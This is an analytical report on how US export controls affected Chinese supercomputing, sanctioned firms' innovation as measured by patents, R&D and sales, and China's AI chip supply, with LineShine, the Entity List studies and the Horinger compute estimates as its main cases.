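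Hygon survived, and its 56-core processors are used alongside accelerators from another Chinese firm, MetaX, in a new China Telecom machine on the November 2026 TOP500 list. It is the first ranked system with Hygon chips since November 2018, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). The eight-year absence may not reflect serious damage, because for much of that time Chinese operators kept important machines off the list whatever chips they used.

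In April 2021 BIS listed the centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, along with three chip organisations: Tianjin Phytium Information Technology, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center (Federal Register, 2021). Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said supercomputing was vital to developing nuclear and hypersonic weapons (ITPro, *US limits exports to Chinese supercomputing entities*).

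The more serious threat to Phytium and Hygon was losing their manufacturers. Both design processors but own no factories, and a foreign manufacturer may drop a listed company for fear of breaking US rules. Taiwan's TSMC, which had made chips for Phytium, reportedly suspended new orders from it soon after the 2021 listing. A designer in that position has to rework its chip for a Chinese factory with an older process, and the new chip may be slower or use more power.

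The listing came too late to keep Phytium's chips out of an exascale supercomputer, Tianhe-3, which was running in an early form by October 2021. Phytium may already have had enough processors, in which case the listing would have affected the chips it planned to make next.

Some of the centres had also switched to domestic chips before the US listed them in 2021. Jinan had used ShenWei processors since 2011 and Wuxi since 2016. Simply counting Chinese chips at sanctioned centres would therefore overstate the effect of the 2021 listings by including machines that were already there.

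### The machines that left the rankings

China then stopped reporting its best computers, though accounts differ on when. Harold (2026), in *China’s LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs*, puts the last Linpack submission in 2019. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* dates the withdrawal of the fastest systems to about 2021, after the listings, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) puts the end of submissions in 2023. The dates may differ partly because one account counts flagships and another counts any new Chinese machine.

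Tom's Hardware reports that researchers in China have told Dongarra they were barred from entering their machines in the rankings, and that he attributes the gaps to a wish to avoid American attention. The sanctions thus made Chinese supercomputing harder to observe, an effect that neither side of the debate usually counts. In 2022 an American machine, Frontier, became the first on the list to pass an exaflop, and a reader of the rankings might have concluded that the sanctions had worked.

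Papers competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific supercomputing, however, suggested that two Chinese machines had reached exascale before Frontier, which entered service in May 2022. *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (Morgan, 2026) collects leaked details about both. Sunway OceanLight, in Qingdao, was reportedly running in March 2021 and reached about 1.22 exaflops. Tianhe-3, at the listed Guangzhou centre, reached about 1.3 exaflops as a prototype in October 2021 and perhaps 1.57 when NUDT completed it in December 2023. TOP500 has never ranked either machine, so their speeds and dates are less certain than Frontier's.

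| Machine | In operation | Site | Linpack score, petaflops | Was the site listed at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway BlueLight | 2011 | Jinan | 0.8 | No |
| Tianhe-2 | 2013 | Guangzhou | 33.9 | No |
| Sunway TaihuLight | 2016 | Wuxi | 93 | No |
| Tianhe-2A | Late 2017 | Guangzhou | 95 (theoretical peak) | Yes |
| Sunway OceanLight | About March 2021 | Qingdao | About 1,220 (unofficial) | Not in the 2015 or 2021 rounds |
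| Tianhe-3 | October 2021, enlarged by December 2023 | Guangzhou | About 1,300, then 1,570 (unofficial) | Yes |
| LineShine | Ranked June 2026 | Shenzhen | 2,198 | Yes |

OceanLight used chips from an old 14-nanometre process. Morgan describes both machines as hot, bulky and presumably expensive because China had to rely on older manufacturing. A government that wants to design aircraft and nuclear weapons may accept those drawbacks. The evidence is therefore consistent with the sanction raising the price of exascale computing without preventing it, although nobody outside China knows how much the price rose.

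### LineShine and its return to the list

In June 2026 LineShine became the first Chinese machine to lead the TOP500 ranking since 2017, with a score of 2.198 exaflops. It is at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, which BIS added to the Entity List in 2021. It kept first place in November, as Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported. China had 18 systems on the November list and the United States had 163, but the Chinese total is close to meaningless after years of withheld submissions.

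The Shenzhen centre is a better example of substitution than Wuxi, because its first large machine, Nebulae, ran on Intel and Nvidia chips in 2010. The centre's LineShine system has no GPUs or other separate accelerators. Its 304-core LX2 processor serves as both CPU and accelerator, with circuits for matrix arithmetic built into each core. LineShine has 22,680 nodes with two processors each, or 45,360 chips in total (Dongarra, 2026, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*).

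Hardware development began in 2023, when the centre had been on the Entity List for about two years and the countrywide controls had also cut off access to Nvidia's best chips. World Trade Scanner's *China’s LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race* reports Dongarra's remark that US limits on GPUs and chipmaking machines led China to invest in its own designs. He was talking about the countrywide controls, which would have given an unlisted centre in Shenzhen much the same reason to avoid GPUs.

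The project also drew on a decade of experience. LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, presented the Tianhe-2A plan in 2015 and now directs both the Shenzhen and Guangzhou centres, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). If the 2015 ban sped up Chinese supercomputing, it probably did so partly through people like Lu, whose experience replacing one American chip would help them do without the next.

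Scientists are using the machine. Teams submitted 14 papers based on it for the 2026 Gordon Bell awards, and six became finalists. One project screened 10 trillion possible drug compounds in 22.6 hours. Tianhe-2, by contrast, was two-thirds idle in 2014.

It is less clear why the centre submitted a score this time. LineShine's designers told Dongarra that they had built it without government funding and so felt free to submit, a surprising claim about a machine at a national centre and one that is hard to check. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that China hoped to persuade people that export controls were useless. Whatever the reason, submission was voluntary, and a Chinese centre would probably not have submitted a machine that had run three years late or missed its target, so LineShine can't show how sanctioned centres do on average. At least one other new Chinese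 exascale system, a 5,632-node machine that appears in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), has no ranking.

### Fastest at 64-bit arithmetic

Linpack measures how quickly a computer solves a very large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Solving *n* equations takes roughly (2/3)*n*³ operations. For LineShine's run, *n* was 37,647,359, which gives 3.6 × 10²² operations and takes about four and a half hours at 2.198 exaflops.

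Scientists need that precision because small rounding errors can build up and ruin a long simulation. AI models can work with much lower precision, and developers usually train them with 16 bits or fewer. The mixed-precision benchmark, HPL-MxP, is closer to AI training. In it, the computer solves a similar set of equations mostly in low precision, then corrects the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit one.

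TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives the scores for LineShine and for El Capitan, the American nuclear-weapons supercomputer it displaced. El Capitan's power figure is calculated from its speed and efficiency.

| Measure | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Linpack, 64-bit (exaflops) | 2.198 | 1.809 |
| HPL-MxP, mixed precision (exaflops) | 7.92 | 16.7 |
| Speed-up from lower precision | 3.6 times | 9.2 times |
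| HPCG, memory-heavy scientific work (petaflops) | 22.00 | 17.41 |
| Power during Linpack (megawatts) | 42.2 | About 29.7 |
| Linpack efficiency (gigaflops per watt) | 52.07 | 60.94 |

LineShine is about 20 per cent faster than El Capitan on Linpack but less than half as fast on mixed precision, where two other American machines also beat it. Better software won't narrow that gap much. LineShine's LX2 chips double their speed each time the numbers halve in length, so going from 64 to 16 bits can make the machine at most four times faster, and it is already 3.6 times faster. El Capitan's AMD chips devote far more of their circuitry to short numbers.

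The energy gap also depends on the task. LineShine uses about 17 per cent more energy than El Capitan for each Linpack operation. On the mixed-precision test, it uses about three times as much per operation if both machines draw similar power. An LX2 draws 690 watts and can perform 241 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, draws about 700 watts and can perform around 990 trillion.

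At its theoretical peak, LineShine, the world's top-ranked supercomputer, does about as much 16-bit arithmetic as 11,000 H100s. American companies run far larger AI clusters but mostly don't enter them in the TOP500. Goodrich told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if they did. Harold concludes that export controls didn't stop China from building a supercomputer but have so far stopped it from building an AI supercomputer. The first claim is right, but the second is too broad, because LineShine is one centre's design for scientific work, and a Chinese company with a large cluster of Ascend chips has no more reason to enter the TOP500 than most American companies do.

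### Who made the chip?

LineShine, which news reports often call entirely Chinese, is mostly Chinese in design, but its LX2 processor uses an instruction set licensed from Arm, a British company. Morgan attributes the LX2 to the Shenzhen centre and Huawei. ServeTheHome's *Arm CPUs Take Number 1 in Latest Top500 List with Chinese LineShine* also names Huawei, but more cautiously. The centre has not named a chip vendor.

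The software is also good circumstantial evidence for Huawei's involvement, though it doesn't show how the work was divided. A physics paper from October 2026, *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos*, lists two Huawei products, the BiSheng compiler and Hyper MPI, among the tools its researchers used on LineShine.

Much less is known about manufacturing. Dongarra inspected the machine but lists the manufacturer and fabrication process as "not stated". Tom's Hardware suggests SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process, because US rules should have stopped the designers from using TSMC. That assumes the rules worked, but Huawei's shell companies obtained far more processor dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip package) from TSMC than the roughly 91,000 that LineShine needed, at two per LX2.

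The origin of Huawei's Kunpeng 930 server chip is also disputed. TrendForce (2025) relayed reports from a teardown that TSMC had made the main computing dies and SMIC a simpler supporting one, but other accounts disagreed. Since taking that chip apart has not settled its origin, the origin of a chip inside a guarded computer centre is very likely to remain unsettled.

It is also unclear where LineShine's memory came from. Every LX2 contains 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that AI accelerators also need. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was making it in volume as late as November 2026, and that Huawei was shipping such memory without naming a source. LineShine's supply could have come from a stockpile of foreign parts, from smuggling or from small-scale Chinese production. LineShine strongly suggests that China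 can design a leading supercomputer without American processors, but until the source of the memory is identified, it is weak evidence that China can manufacture one alone.

### How far the case carries over to AI

The supercomputing centres needed few chips by the standards of AI. LineShine's 45,360 processors contain about 1.45 petabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough for about 11,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which use 128 gigabytes each. Huawei reportedly planned to make 750,000 accelerators in one year. Those would need 66 times as much memory, so a stockpile large enough to finish LineShine would add little to China's AI supply.

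The same is true of factory output. Suppose each silicon wafer holds 60 processor dies and only a third of them work. LineShine would need about 4,500 wafers, while 750,000 accelerators with two dies each would need 75,000. A centre that wants one machine can pay for the wasted silicon, but an industry with such low yields has to build extra factories to make up for the waste. TechInsights expects low yields to make SMIC's newest process a poor choice for large AI chips, even though the company can already make phone processors with it (*Can China even build data center AI chips?*, 2026).

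Tianhe-2 cost about $390 million, most of it from the Guangzhou city government, and nobody expected it to pay for itself quickly. Funders may show some of the same patience towards state laboratories like BAAI. But the companies that buy most AI chips have customers and competitors, so a chip that needs four times the electricity is a much bigger problem for them than for a centre that runs one prestigious machine.

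Unlike most AI laboratories, NUDT could also design the replacement chip itself. Despite BIS's accusation about chips, BAAI is unlikely to produce its own Matrix-2000. But it can buy a finished Chinese accelerator from Huawei, which Guangzhou could not do in 2015. BAAI would then probably have to wait in Huawei's queue and adapt its software. Tom's Hardware reports that an AI training run on LineShine also required extensive software redesign to keep the machine's matrix circuits busy.

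American controls also reach further than they did in 2015, when Washington refused Guangzhou one company's processors. Chinese designers could still use foreign factories, and Chinese factories could still buy most foreign tools. An institute that loses Nvidia's chips today depends on suppliers who face restrictions on their own factories, machines and memory. The delay to Chinese AI as a whole could therefore be longer than the one or two years at Guangzhou.

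Even an equal delay would matter more in AI. Tianhe-2 stayed at the top of the world rankings for sixteen months after the ban without its upgrade, but an AI laboratory that trained nothing new for that long would fall far behind.

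## Statistical studies of sanctioned Chinese firms

The supercomputing record covers only a handful of machines, so one good design team or one late delivery can change the overall result. Companies are easier to study because there are many more of them, and they leave customs records, accounts and patent filings from before and after a sanction. Economists have used these to compare sanctioned firms with similar unsanctioned ones. In one of the two strongest studies, affected firms filed about 41 per cent more patents, and in the other they filed about 10 per cent fewer.

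### How the comparison works

Both studies use a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a sanctioned group with the change over the same period in a similar group that was not sanctioned. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Patents per firm each year (invented) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned firms | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Unsanctioned firms | 18 | 28 | +10 |

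After the sanction, the sanctioned firms each filed 6 more patents a year than before, while the other firms each filed 10 more. If the sanctioned firms would also have gained 10 without the sanction, it reduced their filings by 4 patents a year each. A before-and-after comparison of the sanctioned firms alone would suggest that the sanction helped them, because their filings rose.

The two groups can start at different levels, but they must have been following the same trend, an assumption economists call "parallel trends". Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the sanction, but not whether they would have kept doing so without it.

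Suppose the sanctioned firms all make chips, and that in the same year Beijing began subsidies that added 5 patents to each chipmaker's total. Without the sanction, they would have gained 15 patents each, so its effect was −9 patents per firm. But if Beijing paid the subsidies because of the sanction, the combined effect of the sanction and Beijing's response was −4. Many of the disagreements below stem from the difficulty of separating the effects of sanctions and subsidies.

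### Two studies with opposite results

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 US rule that restricted particular goods. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024, World Bank working paper) studies firms that BIS had placed on the Entity List.

| | Liu and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction | 2007 "China Rule" on certain goods with military uses | Entity List, firms added in 2013–2019 |
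| Affected group | Firms that had imported the restricted goods | Sanctioned firms, from 182 found in patent records |
| Comparison group | Importers of goods that officials dropped from the draft rule | Unsanctioned firms in the same sector with similar patent histories |
| Years | 2000–2013 | 2006–2021 |
| R&D spending | +49.1% | Not measured |
| Patent applications | +41.3% | −9.9% |
| Patents adjusted for quality | Not measured | −14.0% |
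| Suppliers | Patents related to restricted goods up 361% | Modest rise in fields that supply ideas to sanctioned ones |

### The 2007 China Rule

The draft rule of July 2006 covered 77 categories of physical goods. After public comment, officials dropped 18, including textile machines, multimeters and diagnostic reagents. The final rule required a licence for the other 59 when an exporter knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use in China. The restricted goods included jet engines, precision machine tools and lasers.

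This is a good comparison because officials had considered restricting both sets of goods. It is imperfect because they chose which to restrict based mainly on military usefulness, then on how much the US exported and whether other countries sold the same goods. Firms that bought the restricted goods may therefore have been doing more advanced work, or work that Beijing was keener to support.

The rule cut the share of firms importing the restricted goods from the US by 18.2 percentage points, from an average of 27 per cent before 2007, and cut the value of those imports by 89.5 per cent. Other foreign suppliers did not make up for the lost US imports, since the value of imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent.

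Affected firms then increased their R&D and patenting, and the number of inventors named on their applications rose by 30.4 per cent. Patents related to the restricted goods rose by 65.1 per cent and other patents by 41.6 per cent, so the firms were doing more than copying the restricted goods.

These percentages start from a low base. In Liu and colleagues' baseline, a firm filed about one patent every four years, so the increase amounts to roughly one extra patent per firm per decade. The 49.1 per cent rise in R&D combines firms that began doing research with firms that expanded it. Only 32 per cent of the pre-2007 observations showed any R&D spending, so the rise does not mean that the typical research department grew by half.

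Two further tests supported only part of the result. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a very similar one, patents still rose, but the rise in R&D became too small to distinguish from zero. When they instead weighted the comparison firms so that their earlier path matched that of the affected group, R&D still rose detectably, but total patents did not. Only patents related to the restricted goods rose detectably in every version, as one would expect if the controls were pushing Chinese firms to replace American products.

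The result for suppliers is the most striking but probably the least reliable. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their related patents, but from a base of about 0.02 per firm per year. The gain was about 0.07 patents per firm per year, or roughly 95 a year across 1,321 suppliers. Their R&D spending did not detectably change.

The tax records that show who sold to whom begin in 2014, so Liu and colleagues used that year's suppliers as a proxy for those of 2007. Their data would therefore include companies that won customers after 2007 by inventing a good substitute, but miss those that tried and went bankrupt before 2014. Both would make the response look bigger.

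Even so, this is the best statistical evidence that American controls led Chinese firms to develop their own versions of restricted goods. It doesn't show how many of those goods the suppliers sold or whether they worked well. The importers seem to have coped fairly well in the meantime, with sales about 3.4 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been.

### Firms on the Entity List

Cao and colleagues started with 375 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, removed the research institutes and government agencies, and found 182 of the remaining firms in a worldwide patent database. Because these firms had filed far more patents than most Chinese companies, the researchers matched each one to unsanctioned firms in its sector with similar patent records. They also controlled for yearly changes in each sector, so that a boom in electronics, for example, would not affect the estimate.

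Cao and colleagues found that firms filed 9.9 per cent fewer patents than expected after a listing. The fall was 14.0 per cent when they gave more weight to more frequently cited patents. Filings at American, European and international patent offices fell by about 16 per cent. This last fall could partly reflect lost foreign business, because a firm that expects to sell less in America has less reason to protect its inventions there.

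The true fall may be larger. BIS lists firms at different times, so an ordinary difference-in-differences estimate can compare newly sanctioned firms with firms sanctioned earlier. If the earlier group is still declining, the newer group's losses look too small. Cao and colleagues used a method that avoids such comparisons and found a fall of about 24 per cent, with a margin of error from about 6 to 38 per cent. Their data are much stronger evidence that a loss occurred than of how large it was.

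The average also combines opposite results for two groups of firms. Firms that had previously worked with American inventors filed about 19 per cent fewer patents after being sanctioned, while those without such a history filed about 56 per cent more. Much of that increase came from firms filing in years when they would otherwise have filed nothing. Among firms that filed at least one patent in a given year, those without American collaborators showed no clear change.

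Cao and colleagues first attributed the overall decline "entirely" to firms with earlier American collaborators, then changed this to "primarily" in a revision, *Technological Decoupling?* (2025). They think the loss of collaboration itself caused the decline, which is plausible because sanctioned firms later named fewer American inventors per patent. But companies with American co-inventors probably also relied more on American chips, instruments and software, and the study can't separate the effect of losing these from the effect of losing collaborators. The distinction matters because Huawei can find another chip supplier but can't replace a research partner in California.

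For companies in the top tenth of their industry by past patents, the estimated fall in total patent applications after the sanction almost disappears. Similarly, the Chinese military university that built the Tianhe-2 supercomputer could design its own replacement for Intel's accelerators.

Sanctions also hurt unsanctioned Chinese firms, which filed about 7 per cent fewer patents in technology fields where sanctioned companies were important, perhaps because American partners became wary of the whole field. If so, comparing a sanctioned laboratory with an unsanctioned one in the same field would understate the damage, because both are worse off.

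The paper also finds modest evidence of domestic innovation. Patents rose in "upstream" fields, whose inventions the sanctioned fields draw on. A field with 10 percentage points more exposure to sanctioned ones had about 5 per cent more patents. The paper's conclusion attributes this rise to "downstream" firms, but its results table shows downstream patents falling. The upstream rise also does not appear in high-technology patents, which would matter most for replacing American chips.

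### Other studies of R&D and patents

Most other researchers have studied companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges, which must publish accounts. Several found that sanctions increased research. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that listed manufacturers raised their R&D intensity by 16.58 per cent in the year after BIS placed them on the Entity List. They attribute part of the increase to government subsidies. The extra R&D had little or even a negative effect on the firms' innovation output.

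R&D intensity can also be misleading. It usually means research spending as a share of sales, so it can rise when sales fall, even if the company spends no more on research. A company that spends 10 on research and sells 100 has an intensity of 10 per cent. If its sales drop to 86 and it still spends 10, its intensity rises to 11.6 per cent, which is about the increase Hu and colleagues found.

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found increases in R&D and patent applications among publicly traded companies between 2017 and 2022. The increases were concentrated in firms that faced stiffer competition and higher costs. However, Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched sanctioned firms with similar ones from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in R&D spending or intensity.

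The most informative of these studies, *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025), covers 2,891 publicly traded manufacturers from 2015 to 2023. Sanctioned firms filed about 28 per cent more applications for invention patents, the most demanding type in China. But the share granted within 18 months fell by 3.6 to 3.9 percentage points, a large drop given that the average share was only about 9 per cent.

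A quickly granted patent is a rough sign of quality. Firms tend to request early examination for valuable inventions, and a clear, original application needs fewer rounds of argument with the examiner. But Chinese officials also give priority to certain industries, so the measure partly reflects government preferences. Quick grants fell mostly in fields that industrial policy did not favour. A steady rate in favoured fields may therefore reflect official priorities as much as steady quality.

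Timing could explain some of the disagreement. Yu, Wang and Zhang's *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* examined publicly traded companies from 2010 to 2017. It found that controls hurt innovation at first, as firms lost high-quality imports and overseas business, but pushed them to invest more in research in the long run. That sequence is plausible, but it can't fully explain the disagreement, because *Trading Quality for Quantity?* found that patent applications rose in the same year as the sanction.

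### Sales, jobs and assets

A firm may file more patents while its business shrinks. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) covers company finances from 2012 to 2024. After BIS placed firms on the Entity List, their revenue fell by 58 per cent relative to similar firms, their workforce by 33 per cent and their total assets by 36 per cent. Their solvency did not measurably change.

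These enormous effects come from a narrow sample. Of the 1,227 sanctioned Chinese firms that Albertson and colleagues identified, only 149 had enough data. To be included, a firm had to report for at least three years after its listing. This excludes firms that collapsed quickly and those that stopped reporting for other reasons, perhaps because they no longer wanted foreign loans. The solvency finding is therefore little help in estimating how many sanctioned firms failed.

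It isn't obvious why restricting what a company can buy would halve its sales. Albertson and colleagues suggest that its products may get worse without American parts, that it may be unable to fill orders, or that customers may see the listing as a warning. A state laboratory could also suffer without those parts, but it has no comparable sales to lose.

Investors expected some of the lost business to go to Chinese suppliers. In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (2025), a preliminary paper, Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that around the announcement of a sanctions listing, shares in the sanctioned firm's American suppliers did worse than expected and shares in its Chinese suppliers did better. Albertson and colleagues also cite work by Crosignani and others, who found that Chinese companies formed enough new ties with Chinese and other non-American suppliers to offset the ones they lost.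 This is fairly direct evidence of substitution, though it doesn't show that the new suppliers' parts are as good.

### Why the results point different ways

The biggest difference is probably that the 2007 rule restricted products, while the Entity List restricts organisations. Under the 2007 rule, a firm that lost access to an American lathe could still buy American computers and work with American engineers, so it had most of what it needed to solve that specific problem. A firm on the Entity List needs a licence for nearly everything American, and its foreign partners may decide that dealing with it is too risky. The estimated losses fit this explanation, with sales falling by about 3 per cent under the product rule and by 58 per cent after a listing, though the two samples are very different.

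Countrywide chip controls restrict particular products, as the 2007 rule did, so the 2007 result is more relevant to them than to BAAI's listing. But it may overstate how easily Chinese firms can respond, because the chip controls also restrict the tools and memory needed to make replacements, and many of the goods restricted in 2007 were simpler than an AI accelerator.

The period also matters because Chinese firms filed few patents in 2007 and had plenty of room to grow. By the period the Entity List studies cover, many of the affected companies were already major innovators with valuable foreign connections to lose. These later studies mostly end too soon to show a slow recovery. For a firm that BIS listed in 2019, Cao and colleagues have only about two years of later data.

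The choice of comparison group explains some of the conflict among studies of the Entity List. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* compares sanctioned firms with the other publicly traded manufacturers. Its main model controls for fixed differences between firms and for changes common to all of them, but not for changes specific to one industry. Many of the sanctioned firms make computers and communications equipment. If that industry began patenting faster after 2018 for other reasons, such as Beijing's spending on chips, the model would count some of the increase as an effect of sanctions. Cao and colleagues control for industry-specific changes, which is a good reason to trust their result more.

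The study also covers firms that are not publicly traded. Several of the papers that report higher innovation use similar lists of publicly traded companies and similar methods, so they may share the same error. The number of such papers is therefore less persuasive than it looks.

Subsidies are harder to account for because they are partly a response to the sanctions. Hu and colleagues find that sanctioned firms did more R&D partly because the government gave them money. The Chinese government would count that increase as a success, and US officials should count it among the sanctions' effects. But it isn't evidence that the firms found a cheaper or better way to innovate, and the money might have produced more elsewhere. Some studies of Russia after 2014 similarly found that sanctioned companies grew because Moscow compensated them with subsidies, contracts and loans.

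### State-owned firms

The studies also conflict over which firms respond more, though less than they appear to. Liu and colleagues found the increase in innovation mainly among private firms, while Hu and colleagues found a stronger R&D response in state-owned ones. Knowing which firms respond more would help in assessing state AI institutes.

Liu and colleagues have good evidence that private firms responded, but almost none about state-owned firms. They had 70,311 yearly observations of private firms and only 972 of state-owned ones. Their estimate for state-owned firms is so imprecise that it is compatible with either a large rise or a large fall in R&D.

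The two studies also cover different periods and measure different things. State firms have easier access to subsidies, so they may find it easier to raise R&D spending on request, whether or not it produces much. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* supports this reading. State and private firms increased their patent applications by similar amounts, but the fall in patents granted quickly was concentrated in state firms. If state institutes behave like state firms, sanctions could lead them to spend more and announce more without producing better research.

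### What patents measure

A patent application is a claim to an invention, but firms also file for other reasons, including subsidies and good relations with officials. Chinese local governments paid for patent filings for years. Liu and colleagues include utility models, a type of Chinese patent that faces a less rigorous examination, while Cao and colleagues count only invention patents. Liu and colleagues also found a rise in granted invention patents, so weak applications can't explain their whole result.

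Citations are a better measure of quality, but they take years to accumulate, and the sanctions are recent. Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* that Chinese patenting has become narrower and less innovative over time, and that foreign knowledge plays a much smaller part in it. A sanctioned firm's patents could therefore get worse simply because most Chinese patents did, so a comparison group is essential.

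Patents are a particularly poor measure of the quality of AI models. A laboratory can train an excellent model and publish it openly without patenting anything. A laboratory short of chips can also patent several ways to save memory while its models fall further behind, and an economist counting patents would record the shortage as good for innovation.

### From firms to state institutes

None of these studies estimates how a listing affects a laboratory like BAAI or Peng Cheng. Cao and colleagues excluded research institutes and kept only companies affiliated with them. The other studies of the Entity List rely on company accounts or stock-exchange membership, which state laboratories generally lack. The data in all of the studies end before BIS listed the two laboratories in 2025.

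Companies and state institutes also have different incentives. A company that loses its American parts may lose customers, which gives it a strong reason to find a replacement. State funders can be more patient, as they were with the supercomputers. For an institute's researchers, studies of scientific papers and co-authorship are a better guide than patents.

The Entity List studies may also overstate how much a listing now reduces an institute's chip supply, because the listings studied by Cao and colleagues came before the countrywide chip controls. Their finding about American collaborators may apply better to BAAI, since working with an unlisted laboratory still carries less legal risk for a foreign partner.

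## Estimates of China's AI chip supply and compute shortage

Patents and company accounts give only indirect evidence of a chip shortage, so several research groups have tried to estimate China's chip supply. Nobody publishes a full tally, so they infer it from sales, factory output, memory supplies, power use and satellite images. Their estimates cover China as a whole and can't isolate the effect of listing BAAI or Peng Cheng, but they give a good idea of what hardware any Chinese institute could hope to get.

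### How analysts count

AI chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Most analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares speeds at 8-bit precision, following Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Peak speed overstates the practical performance of chips with slow memory or poor software, which spend much of their time waiting for data.

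Officials at a Chinese computing conference put the national total at 788 exaflops of 16-bit computing in June 2025, as Tao (2025) reports in *China's AI compute centers*. That is about 800,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of the total, which implies a total of about 2 million by the end of 2025. Six months of growth explains some of the difference, and officials have an obvious reason to leave smuggled chips out of their statistics.

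| What analysts count | How they convert it into compute | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Units sold times speed | Misses smuggled chips and includes chips nobody has installed yet |
| Factory output | Wafers times working processors per wafer | Factories keep their yields secret, and a processor also needs memory |
| Memory supply | Gigabytes available divided by gigabytes per chip | Relies on guesses about stockpiles and smuggling |
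| Data-centre power | Megawatts divided by power per chip | Racks may be empty or hold older chips |
| Satellite images | Cooling equipment, then megawatts, then chips | Can't identify the chips or their users |

Epoch's estimate of Huawei's memory stockpile depends heavily on the assumed share of foreign memory that went to Huawei. Chinese buyers collected about 13 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory, at 16 gigabytes each, before US limits took effect. Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of them, or about 166 million gigabytes. It then subtracts 122 million gigabytes for the chips Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025, assuming that a fifth of them failed in packaging. The remaining 45 million or so is enough for 280,000 more Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best chip of 2025. If Huawei got only 70 per cent of the stacks, it has enough left for 150,000.

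Smuggled chips are even harder to count. Epoch found evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations. After allowing for chips that investigators had missed, it estimated a total of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a report from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. If each H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, that would be roughly a million H100s. This is within Epoch's range, which is reassuring because the two methods are quite different.

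### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei has built one of China's largest AI data centres in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*) used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power its computers can use. Coolers must remove the heat the computers produce, so their number and size indicate this capacity. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. In some images, coloured ghosting around the fans suggested that they were turning and that three of the buildings were in use.

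Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) multiplies the capacity by about 76 per cent, the reported share of occupied racks in the surrounding district, to get 170 megawatts for the three buildings. Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei installed the chips it was selling four months earlier. They estimate that the buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

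The 90 per cent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between 3 and 12 per cent of that system's capacity.

Tao cites Epoch estimates that the United States has about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 15 per cent, a roughly fivefold gap. The gap between their largest sites is much wider, probably because American companies have put more of their chips in one place. That concentration helps a company train a single very large model but matters less for serving millions of ordinary requests.

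### What Huawei makes

Epoch estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. The Ascends are also much slower, so Huawei's 2026 output would be about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of Chinese AI compute production, which implies around 1.1 million H100-equivalents from all Chinese designers, including Cambricon and Alibaba.

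| Huawei's estimated 2026 output | Chips | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower conventional memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of these chips need foreign memory, and because they are faster than average, they account for about two-fifths of the compute. Many of the 910C's processor dies also came from TSMC. A Chinese laboratory that installs 910Cs has replaced Nvidia, but it may still depend on parts from Taiwan and South Korea.

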